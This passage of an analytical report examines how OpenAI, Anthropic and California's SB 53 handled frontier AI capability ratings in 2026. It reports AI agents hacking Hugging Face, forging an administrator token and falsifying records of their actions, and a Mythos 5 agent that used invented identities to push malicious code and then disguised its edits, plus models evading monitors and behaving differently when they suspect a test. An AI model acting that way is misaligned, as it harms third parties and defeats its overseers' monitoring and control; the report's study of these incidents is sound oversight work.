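All of this evidence concerns the zero-day clause. In the announcement, OpenAI reported no test in which Astra planned and carried out a whole attack on an organisation, as the strategy clause would require. Meeting either clause is enough for a Critical rating, so the lack of such a test does not undermine it. The browser and operating-system exploits are good evidence for the rating, although outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of how the model produced them.

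### The training pauses and the promised halt

OpenAI slowed its work that summer because of both the intrusion and the doubt about Astra. The company said on 18 August that, right after the intrusion, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each type of work to decide whether it could safely resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. In the week of the first Astra announcement, OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference that the company was slowing its tests while it improved its security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

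Because of the doubt about Astra, OpenAI paused internal activities that involved the model and did not meet stricter security controls. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Before the intrusion, it had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest. It had not monitored the research model that broke into Hugging Face. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, The Next Web reported. In the new system, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at each token (a word fragment that the model reads or writes) and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring required about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

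The company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, restarting it on 28 August after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It was still delaying some smaller experiments on 1 September.

These measures took time and money, but they fell short of the halt that OpenAI had promised for Critical models in its Preparedness Framework. After the two-week pause, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and on 18 August some of Astra's training and testing already met the new requirements. The runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, so OpenAI apparently resumed work on a more capable successor four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping and that the industry had settled on the milder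 word "pacing".

OpenAI could argue that its framework did not require a halt while Astra was only possibly Critical. The framework does require extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, and the company added some. By the time the rating was firm, OpenAI had also published a list of what Critical safeguards must achieve, and the framework required a halt only until the company had specified those safeguards. Both points are fair readings of the text, but together they leave little of the promise to halt, because a company can avoid halting altogether by writing the standard while the rating is pending.

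The standard was also vague. Safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra against hardened systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. Under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to set an efficacy threshold, or minimum level of performance, for each safeguard. The company reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not say in the announcement what score would have been too low.

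OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models a second time, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an agent working on a training task had sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the work stopped after two and a half hours. In the spring and summer, comparable signs had gone weeks without an effective response. EconoTimes describes an investigation and a repair to the security gap but does not mention a reassessment of the model's tier.

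### From rating to release in two days

By 10 August, OpenAI was saying that it would eventually release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It did not determine whether the model was Critical until three weeks later. When it announced the rating, it said Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. It declined to give a date for general availability, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported, and then released the model two days later. OpenAI had said in August that it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing, but everyone else had two days to examine the published case for the rating before general release.

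According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI at first released Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers, whom it refused to name. For other users, it relied on the model's refusals, filters against misuse and monitoring of the model's own behaviour.

Much of the case for release concerned propensity. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test that had led to the intrusion, and added surrounding systems that a model could attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked these systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. On 9 September, however, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify how this test related to Astra's training and to the intrusion, and to warn that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. A clean score is weaker evidence if the model has trained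 on similar situations or can tell that it is being tested.

OpenAI also reported at the launch that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It said the model was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks when testers told it to. OpenAI stressed that these results came mainly from tests in which it had asked the model to hide. Still, monitoring was one of the safeguards the release depended on. Under the framework, the same advisory group and leaders judge both whether a model is Critical and whether its safeguards are good enough, so a severe rating doesn't necessarily delay a release for long.

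### Why OpenAI rated Astra and not the research model

OpenAI had two models that summer that might have been Critical, but it published a rating only for the one that took no part in the intrusion. Part of the reason may be that tests are easier to interpret than incidents. Testers know the target and its defences, can repeat the attempt, and can see whether one model produced a working exploit, whereas the record of the intrusion mixes the work of hundreds of agents. OpenAI's procedure also favours tests, because it sets "indicative thresholds" for automated evaluations but not for incidents. These are scores, fixed in advance, that suggest a model may have crossed a capability threshold.

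But the framework also bases a determination on "the totality of available evidence", and on 6 August OpenAI needed only enough doubt to say that it could not rule out a Critical ability. The record of the intrusion seems to provide that much doubt. Better evidence explains how OpenAI could be confident about Astra by September, but not why the company did not publicly express any doubt about the research model.

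Astra's planned release is a better explanation. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI intends to release, and the company publishes its findings for major deployments, so it could hardly have launched Astra without a rating. It has more discretion over internal models. An agent used only inside the company falls under the framework if it substantially advances what such systems can do, and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. The Critical cybersecurity ratings that OpenAI gave two more products in November, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, also fit this pattern, according to EconoTimes's report of them. If release prompts the published rating, OpenAI can keep a dangerous model inside the company without publishing an assessment of it.

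The intrusion probably also made OpenAI more cautious, although the company presents the two matters as separate. A spokesperson told Fortune that Astra was late "because everything was paused after Hugging Face", and because OpenAI then spent extra time on safety. Staff had just learned that they had underestimated one model, so they had good reason to examine the next more closely. But Astra's exploits would have been strong grounds for a Critical rating even without the intrusion. Caution more plausibly explains why OpenAI announced its doubt within a day instead of waiting for the system card.

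### The Preparedness team, the share offering and the dismissals

OpenAI had reorganised its assessment of severe risks shortly before it assessed Astra. On 18 August it denied a *Financial Times* report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The Next Web published the denial in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). A spokesperson said the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report, and The Next Web acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its own article.

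TNW treats it as undisputed that senior staff within existing teams took over responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. TNW objected that no single team now had the whole picture, and noted that OpenAI had not said who made the August decision about Astra. It also gave the case for the change, which is that a central team's warnings can be filed and forgotten, while specialists who sit beside the engineers may notice problems sooner. The reorganisation made it harder for outsiders to know whose judgement they were relying on, but it evidently did not prevent a severe assessment, since OpenAI publicly raised the possibility of its first Critical rating within about a week of the reported break-up.

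OpenAI described the changes as streamlining, and they came ahead of an expected public share offering. A company about to sell shares has a reason to launch its best product on time, but also a reason not to conceal a danger over which investors could later sue. A Critical rating also has some benefit for the company, because customers learn from it that the model is unusually capable. No public evidence shows that any of these conflicting incentives decided Astra's rating.

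On 9 October, five weeks after the release, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator that had helped investigate the intrusion, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement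 about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. The dismissals came too late to affect Astra's rating, but they could affect later ones. Employees are often the first to see evidence that a rating is too low, and evaluators such as METR depend on them for context. Whatever OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals, if staff now hesitate to share doubts about a rating, those doubts will take longer to reach anyone who can reopen it.

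### The unfinished revision of the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI rated Astra under the 2025 text of the framework. Two weeks earlier, on 18 August, it had promised to "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment and better reflect future models. Press reports called this a "rewrite". The Next Web wrote that OpenAI thought the framework, which dated mostly from December 2023, no longer suited the systems the company was building.

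OpenAI published its fullest later account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November. Under it, a model moves from research to use by employees and then to release to outside users, with a safety review required before each move. During research OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage. Any employee can propose an incident for public disclosure, and the advisory group settles disagreements about whether to publish.

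These rules would have helped in July, and OpenAI says it has since held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its safety standards. But the November publication describes how OpenAI contains its models and does not replace the framework for rating them, and the company was still using the High and Critical tiers for new models that month. EconoTimes mentions no new rule that OpenAI must reconsider a model's rating after an incident.

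Judging by their stated aims, OpenAI's other autumn publications did not supply one either. Its planned framework for safety cases concerns training runs. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, a list that does not include the capability rating. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared industry-wide safety standards. By early December, three and a half months after the promise, OpenAI appeared not to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework.

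The old version is becoming less useful for cybersecurity because OpenAI's leading models are now in its highest tier, Critical. If one of them causes an incident that reveals much greater ability than its tests did, a reassessment could change the model's safeguards but not its rating.

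## Anthropic's threshold decisions and the UK test incident of July 2026

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, although it had not determined that the model needed them. OpenAI reached a similar position fifteen months later, when it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra.

### The precautionary rating of Claude Opus 4

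The rating concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses Anthropic's lower threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use such a weapon. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had to show that a new model was far enough below each threshold. It promised that if it couldn't, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold, install the stronger safeguards and check that the model did not need the next level of safeguards.

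Some of the evidence came from a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had help from Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet, according to Anthropic's system card for the model. The trial did not prove that the model had crossed the threshold, because it tested only whether people could plan to acquire a weapon, not whether they could do it. But Anthropic could no longer argue that the danger was clearly absent, as it could for every earlier model.

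This standard of proof saves time. To prove a crossing, testers might have to watch novices make a working weapon, which nobody could responsibly allow. The standard also gives a company that would rather not know the answer no reason to leave its tests inconclusive.

Level 3 safeguards burden both the company and its users. They include automated filters on the model's conversations and tighter controls against theft. The filters use computing power and can block legitimate biologists unless Anthropic vets and exempts them. A company can bear this burden when it already knows how to build the safeguards. The burden would be much greater if the next level required protection against theft by hostile states, as Anthropic's upper threshold for AI research did.

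Anthropic had also eased the Level 3 standard slightly just before applying it. Eight days before the release, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that Level 3 security had to withstand. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only insiders compromised by a state (Anthropic 2026, list of policy changes). Anthropic called the revision minor.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the AI research threshold

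Anthropic tracks automated AI research because a model that speeds up this work could bring every other danger sooner. Version 2.2 of the policy set two thresholds. A model crossed the lower one if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", and the upper one if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of AI capabilities. If a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic needed Level 3 security and had to write an affirmative case, which identified the main risks from a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend and explained how the company had reduced them.

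Anthropic at first accepted that a model was below both thresholds if it could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Models later became able to do these tasks, so Anthropic could no longer rely on that check. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

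By then the model had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests. The finding rested largely on a small survey of staff, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. They knew the work and the model better than any outsider could, but their employer's obligations depended on their answers. The survey's standard was also demanding, since a model could do most of a junior researcher's job and still not replace one.

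Anthropic supplemented the survey with a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which it published with its threshold finding. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. The report gave the public much of what an affirmative case would have contained, so finding that the model had crossed the threshold would have changed little in practice.

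METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because weeks of use had passed without a major incident. By the same reasoning, a serious incident should count as evidence of higher risk.

### Three new wordings in five months

On 24 February, two weeks after the Opus 4.6 finding, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the entry-level researcher test and kept a threshold close to the old upper one. Anthropic had reworded that threshold twice more by the end of July.

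| In force from | What counted as crossing |
|---|---|
| May 2025 (version 2.2) | Lower: a model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Upper: it can dramatically accelerate the growth of AI capabilities. |
| February 2026 (version 3.0) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. |
| April 2026 (version 3.1) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost; or capabilities are advancing at twice the rate expected without AI's help, plausibly because of automated research. |
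| July 2026 | For acceleration: capabilities are advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of automated research. |

In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) distinguished doubling the rate of progress from doubling researchers' productivity, two ideas that readers had confused. Suppose that computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that, because progress also depends on computing power. Anthropic said this clarification did not significantly change the policy.

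Anthropic justified the February rewrite partly by arguing that pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in the lead. It also said that it could not yet specify which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, and that it had found fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". The Opus 4.6 finding supports the point about tests, since a threshold that a company can assess only by polling its staff is a poor one.

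The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was among the critics of the changed definitions, which he discussed in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a response to Anthropic's August assessment. Anthropic had trouble showing that a model was below a threshold, and two weeks later it removed that threshold and kept a higher one. The timing looks suspicious, but Anthropic was already meeting most of the lower threshold's obligations, so it had little to gain by removing it. It also published the changes.

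Anthropic also changed the burden of proof, which probably matters more than the change in wording. Under version 2.2, the company had to treat a threshold as crossed unless it could rule that out. Since version 3.0, the AI research threshold has counted as crossed only if Anthropic determines that it has been. From April the company needed only a plausible link between automated research and faster progress, but it still had to conclude that the rate of progress had doubled or soon would, so doubt about the rate now favours a lower rating.

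In its first Risk Report under the new policy, Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported that conclusion. By May, Anthropic was planning changes to the public text, and METR (2026) took them into account in an updated review.

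### Later models and the factor of two

The next Risk Report, in August 2026, covered models as of 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable internal model that Anthropic did not plan to release. The company reported that AI was significantly speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

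Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two, and that it thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Admitting that a crossing was plausible would have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed under the rule that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4, but it was not enough under the newer policy.

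METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on extensive access to Anthropic's private data. Anthropic allowed METR to publish the study's main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster.

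Ajeya Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arguing that the threshold "has already been crossed". Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version. She cited METR's findings that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that automation was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued.

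Anthropic has some grounds to disagree with METR. METR's baseline is the previous twelve months, which differs slightly from the policy's baseline, the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Outsiders cannot resolve the disagreement without seeing that evidence.

Cotra notes that Anthropic, in a filing for its share offering in early November, told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies tend to word such warnings cautiously, but this one could also matter under the policy. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to delay development, if necessary, when it was about to build such a model, had clear evidence that no competitor would soon do the same, and lacked a strong argument that it had contained the risk. Competition from OpenAI probably keeps that promise from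 applying.

### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 lacks the cybersecurity safeguards of its general-use counterpart, Claude Fable 5. In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Mythos 5 alongside six other models. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had turned off the developers' misuse filters and allowed internet access so that it could measure the most the models could do.

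Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the code. One agent also posted public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind, much as OpenAI's agents had shared discoveries during the Hugging Face intrusion.

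On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They found no resulting harm, though AISI thought that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it. AISI published its account on 4 August.

AISI accepted part of the blame. Some prompts had wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope, though agents misbehaved in runs without this error too. AISI, an outside tester, had also kept relying on an old judgement about what models could do. It had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

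Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company had no rating it could reopen directly after the incident. The nearest threshold, for sabotage, covers AI systems with extensive access to sensitive assets and "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Mythos 5 showed some capacity for subterfuge, although its deception failed. The test involved no sensitive assets of the kind the threshold describes. The incident mattered mainly as evidence of how Anthropic's models tend to behave, because the company's case for low risk depended partly on that.

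### Replaying the incident

An attack by a model that believes everyone in a test is fictional does not show that it would attack a real person. To investigate whether this belief explained the model's behaviour, AISI researchers recreated the scenario in simulation and published the results on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often decided its targets were simulated but gave invalid reasons. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. AISI's summary of the work (2026) reported that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate.

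These results weaken the excuse of mistaken belief but don't eliminate it, because a model may not believe what a tester tells it. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such conduct as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found similar problems in other companies' models, though to a lesser degree than in Mythos 5.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs more often stated that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of testing explains the drop in attacks, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Counting attacks can't settle this, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would produce the same low count.

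*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which Anthropic published on the same day, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In August, Anthropic had preliminarily concluded that its models had reasoned their way into believing what suited them and had recklessly pursued a narrow goal. It suspected that training tasks a model could pass by cheating had contributed. When researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks, it broke out of simulated test systems and attacked simulated outside companies. Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. This is good evidence that such training can cause the behaviour, but weaker evidence that it did so in Mythos 5.

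### What Anthropic revised

By 14 August, 17 days after AISI discovered the incident, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The Mythos 5 system card (Anthropic, 2026) had also given the alignment risk as "very low", although its summary mistakenly said "low" until Anthropic corrected it on 25 June.

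The incidents probably included others that Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July. Anthropic had looked for similar cases because of OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, and found that Claude models had entered real computer systems during tests built by an outside partner. It first reported three cases and later counted four.

The new estimate appeared quickly partly because a Risk Report was already due that month. But Anthropic did more than its own rules required by citing recent incidents, because the report covered models as they stood on 15 July, before the UK test began.

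Anthropic also changed its safeguards, as described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). It had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test and alerts a person, and it suspended higher-risk training tasks for several weeks. It now required outside testers to keep cybersecurity tests offline by default, state what was out of bounds and confirm that each task had a solution. However, the company appears not to have changed any threshold determination because of the UK incident.

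### METR's October review of the Risk Report

On 20 October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

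The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version. Examples that the company had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. But they had only that document, so they could not check its claims against the underlying records. Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during the company's publication review.

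If the risk is low mainly because models are not yet very capable, the case for safety weakens with each stronger model. A mistaken capability rating would therefore undermine the main reason for METR's agreement. Anthropic had acknowledged a related problem in the spring, when it found errors in the training, monitoring, evaluation and security of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. It judged that the errors posed no significant danger at that model's level of ability but showed a standard of rigour "that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

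### Who could act, and how quickly

Outsiders had more access to evidence in the UK case than after the Hugging Face intrusion. AISI ran the test, held the records, discovered the incident and could rerun the scenario with Mythos 5. It could stop its own tests and publish what it found, but it had no power to change Anthropic's assessment or restrict the model elsewhere.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer were responsible for deciding whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. METR could criticise a Risk Report, and Anthropic's trustees have been able to request an outside review since April 2026, but neither could make that decision. Anthropic also controlled what happened as a result, apart from AISI's decision to end its own runs.

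In the UK incident, the first interval, from the first unsanctioned action to its discovery, lasted at most three days. The revised risk estimate followed within 17 days and the published changes to safeguards within 34, but the incident did not lead to a threshold determination. With Claude Opus 4, a long second interval had been unnecessary because the precautionary rule allowed Anthropic to act without resolving its doubt.

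The decision on the AI research threshold has taken much longer. Anthropic recognised by 10 February that ruling out a crossing was becoming difficult, and nearly nine months later it told investors that it might imminently meet the threshold. It changed the definition three times in between, so the February finding and the November warning were based on different definitions.

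## California's law and the disputes over OpenAI's compliance

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks since 1 January 2026. Its main provisions apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

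### Duties, deadlines and penalties

Each of these companies must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten matters, including how the company assesses capability thresholds, uses outside assessors and manages the danger from models used internally. SB 53 sets no thresholds of its own. It refers to those "used by the large frontier developer", so OpenAI's High and Critical tiers have legal force only because OpenAI chose them. OpenAI may also revise them, as long as it publishes any material change within 30 days and gives its reasons.

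When a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. For models it uses internally, the company sends a summary of any assessment to the California Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public has no right to see these summaries, so OpenAI may have told the state something about July's research model that it has not published.

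The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. Its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably protect a company that underrated a model because test results were ambiguous.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties under these rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it.

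### Who can challenge a rating

SB 53 gives nobody outside the company the power to determine that a model has crossed a threshold. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send and may review reports from the public, but the law doesn't let it test a model or change its tier. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis, but the legislature dropped that requirement. Even those audits would have checked whether a company was following its own protocols, not whether its ratings were right.

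The Attorney General could try to challenge a rating indirectly, by suing a company for failing to comply with its framework. A judge could fairly easily find that OpenAI had skipped a required step, but would have a much harder time finding that it had chosen the wrong rating, because OpenAI's framework leaves the final decision to the company's leadership and defines Critical with vague words such as "many" and "hardened".

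SB 53 protects some employees who raise doubts. They must be responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They may go to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to act. A large developer must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports and monthly updates on its investigation.

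Outside evaluators are not on that list, so SB 53 alone would not protect a researcher who took such a concern to METR, although other whistleblower laws might. This could matter in the dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, one of whom said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public dispute over SB 53 was about what OpenAI had to do after giving a model a rating that nobody contested. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated High for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the rating required. Those safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research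 or hiding its abilities.

OpenAI replied that a High model needs these safeguards only if its cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had already set out this reading in GPT-5.3-Codex's system card. It said that the model had not shown such autonomy, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

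A sensible argument for such a condition is that a model that can write an exploit but soon loses track of its task has little opportunity to carry out a sabotage plan. But the framework requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses a High cybersecurity model widely inside the company, and it makes the cyber rating itself the condition. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

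The Midas Project has the better reading of the text, and OpenAI's reading makes the rule much harder to enforce. An outsider can see that OpenAI has rated a model High, but has to trust the company about the model's autonomy. OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure autonomy, and relied on substitute tests and expert judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That casts doubt on OpenAI's finding but does not refute it, because a model can lead a benchmark and still fall short of whatever level of autonomy OpenAI had in mind.

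If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's good faith might not be a defense. SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements and does not mention failures to comply with a framework, though an honest misreading might reduce the penalty. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by amending its framework before the release. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies beyond following a plan they wrote themselves.

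The complaint was not publicly resolved that month. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. California sued OpenAI in November and opened its case with the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the July intrusion

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The intrusion into Hugging Face injured nobody, and its known financial cost was far below $1 billion.

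The other kind of incident involves deception and requires no harm. The model must use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026), two lawyers at the Institute for Law and AI, examined these conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Despite the title, they concluded only that reporting was "arguably" not mandatory and that the position was "far from clear".

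They doubted that the agents had deceived OpenAI, since the agents might have just used every available means to solve their task. Evidence for deception has grown since then. In August, according to CyberScoop, OpenAI disclosed that one agent had exchanged a forged administrator token for a properly signed one. METR also found that some agents had falsified records of their own actions.

The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. Arnold and Llerena note that ExploitGym was meant to draw out hacking skills in a controlled setting, not to produce an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggests a broader exclusion, describing the law as expressly excluding the kind of test that OpenAI was running.

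They thought the condition about catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, because an intrusion with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of mass death or a billion dollars of damage. One could argue that the condition was met, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and OpenAI itself wrote in August that the abilities on display were "a critical shift in the security landscape".

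OpenAI published no determination for the research model. If it had rated the model Critical, it would have struggled to deny that the incident demonstrated increased catastrophic risk. As it was, OpenAI could decide for itself both how to rate the model and whether it had a duty to report, at least until the Attorney General challenged it in court.

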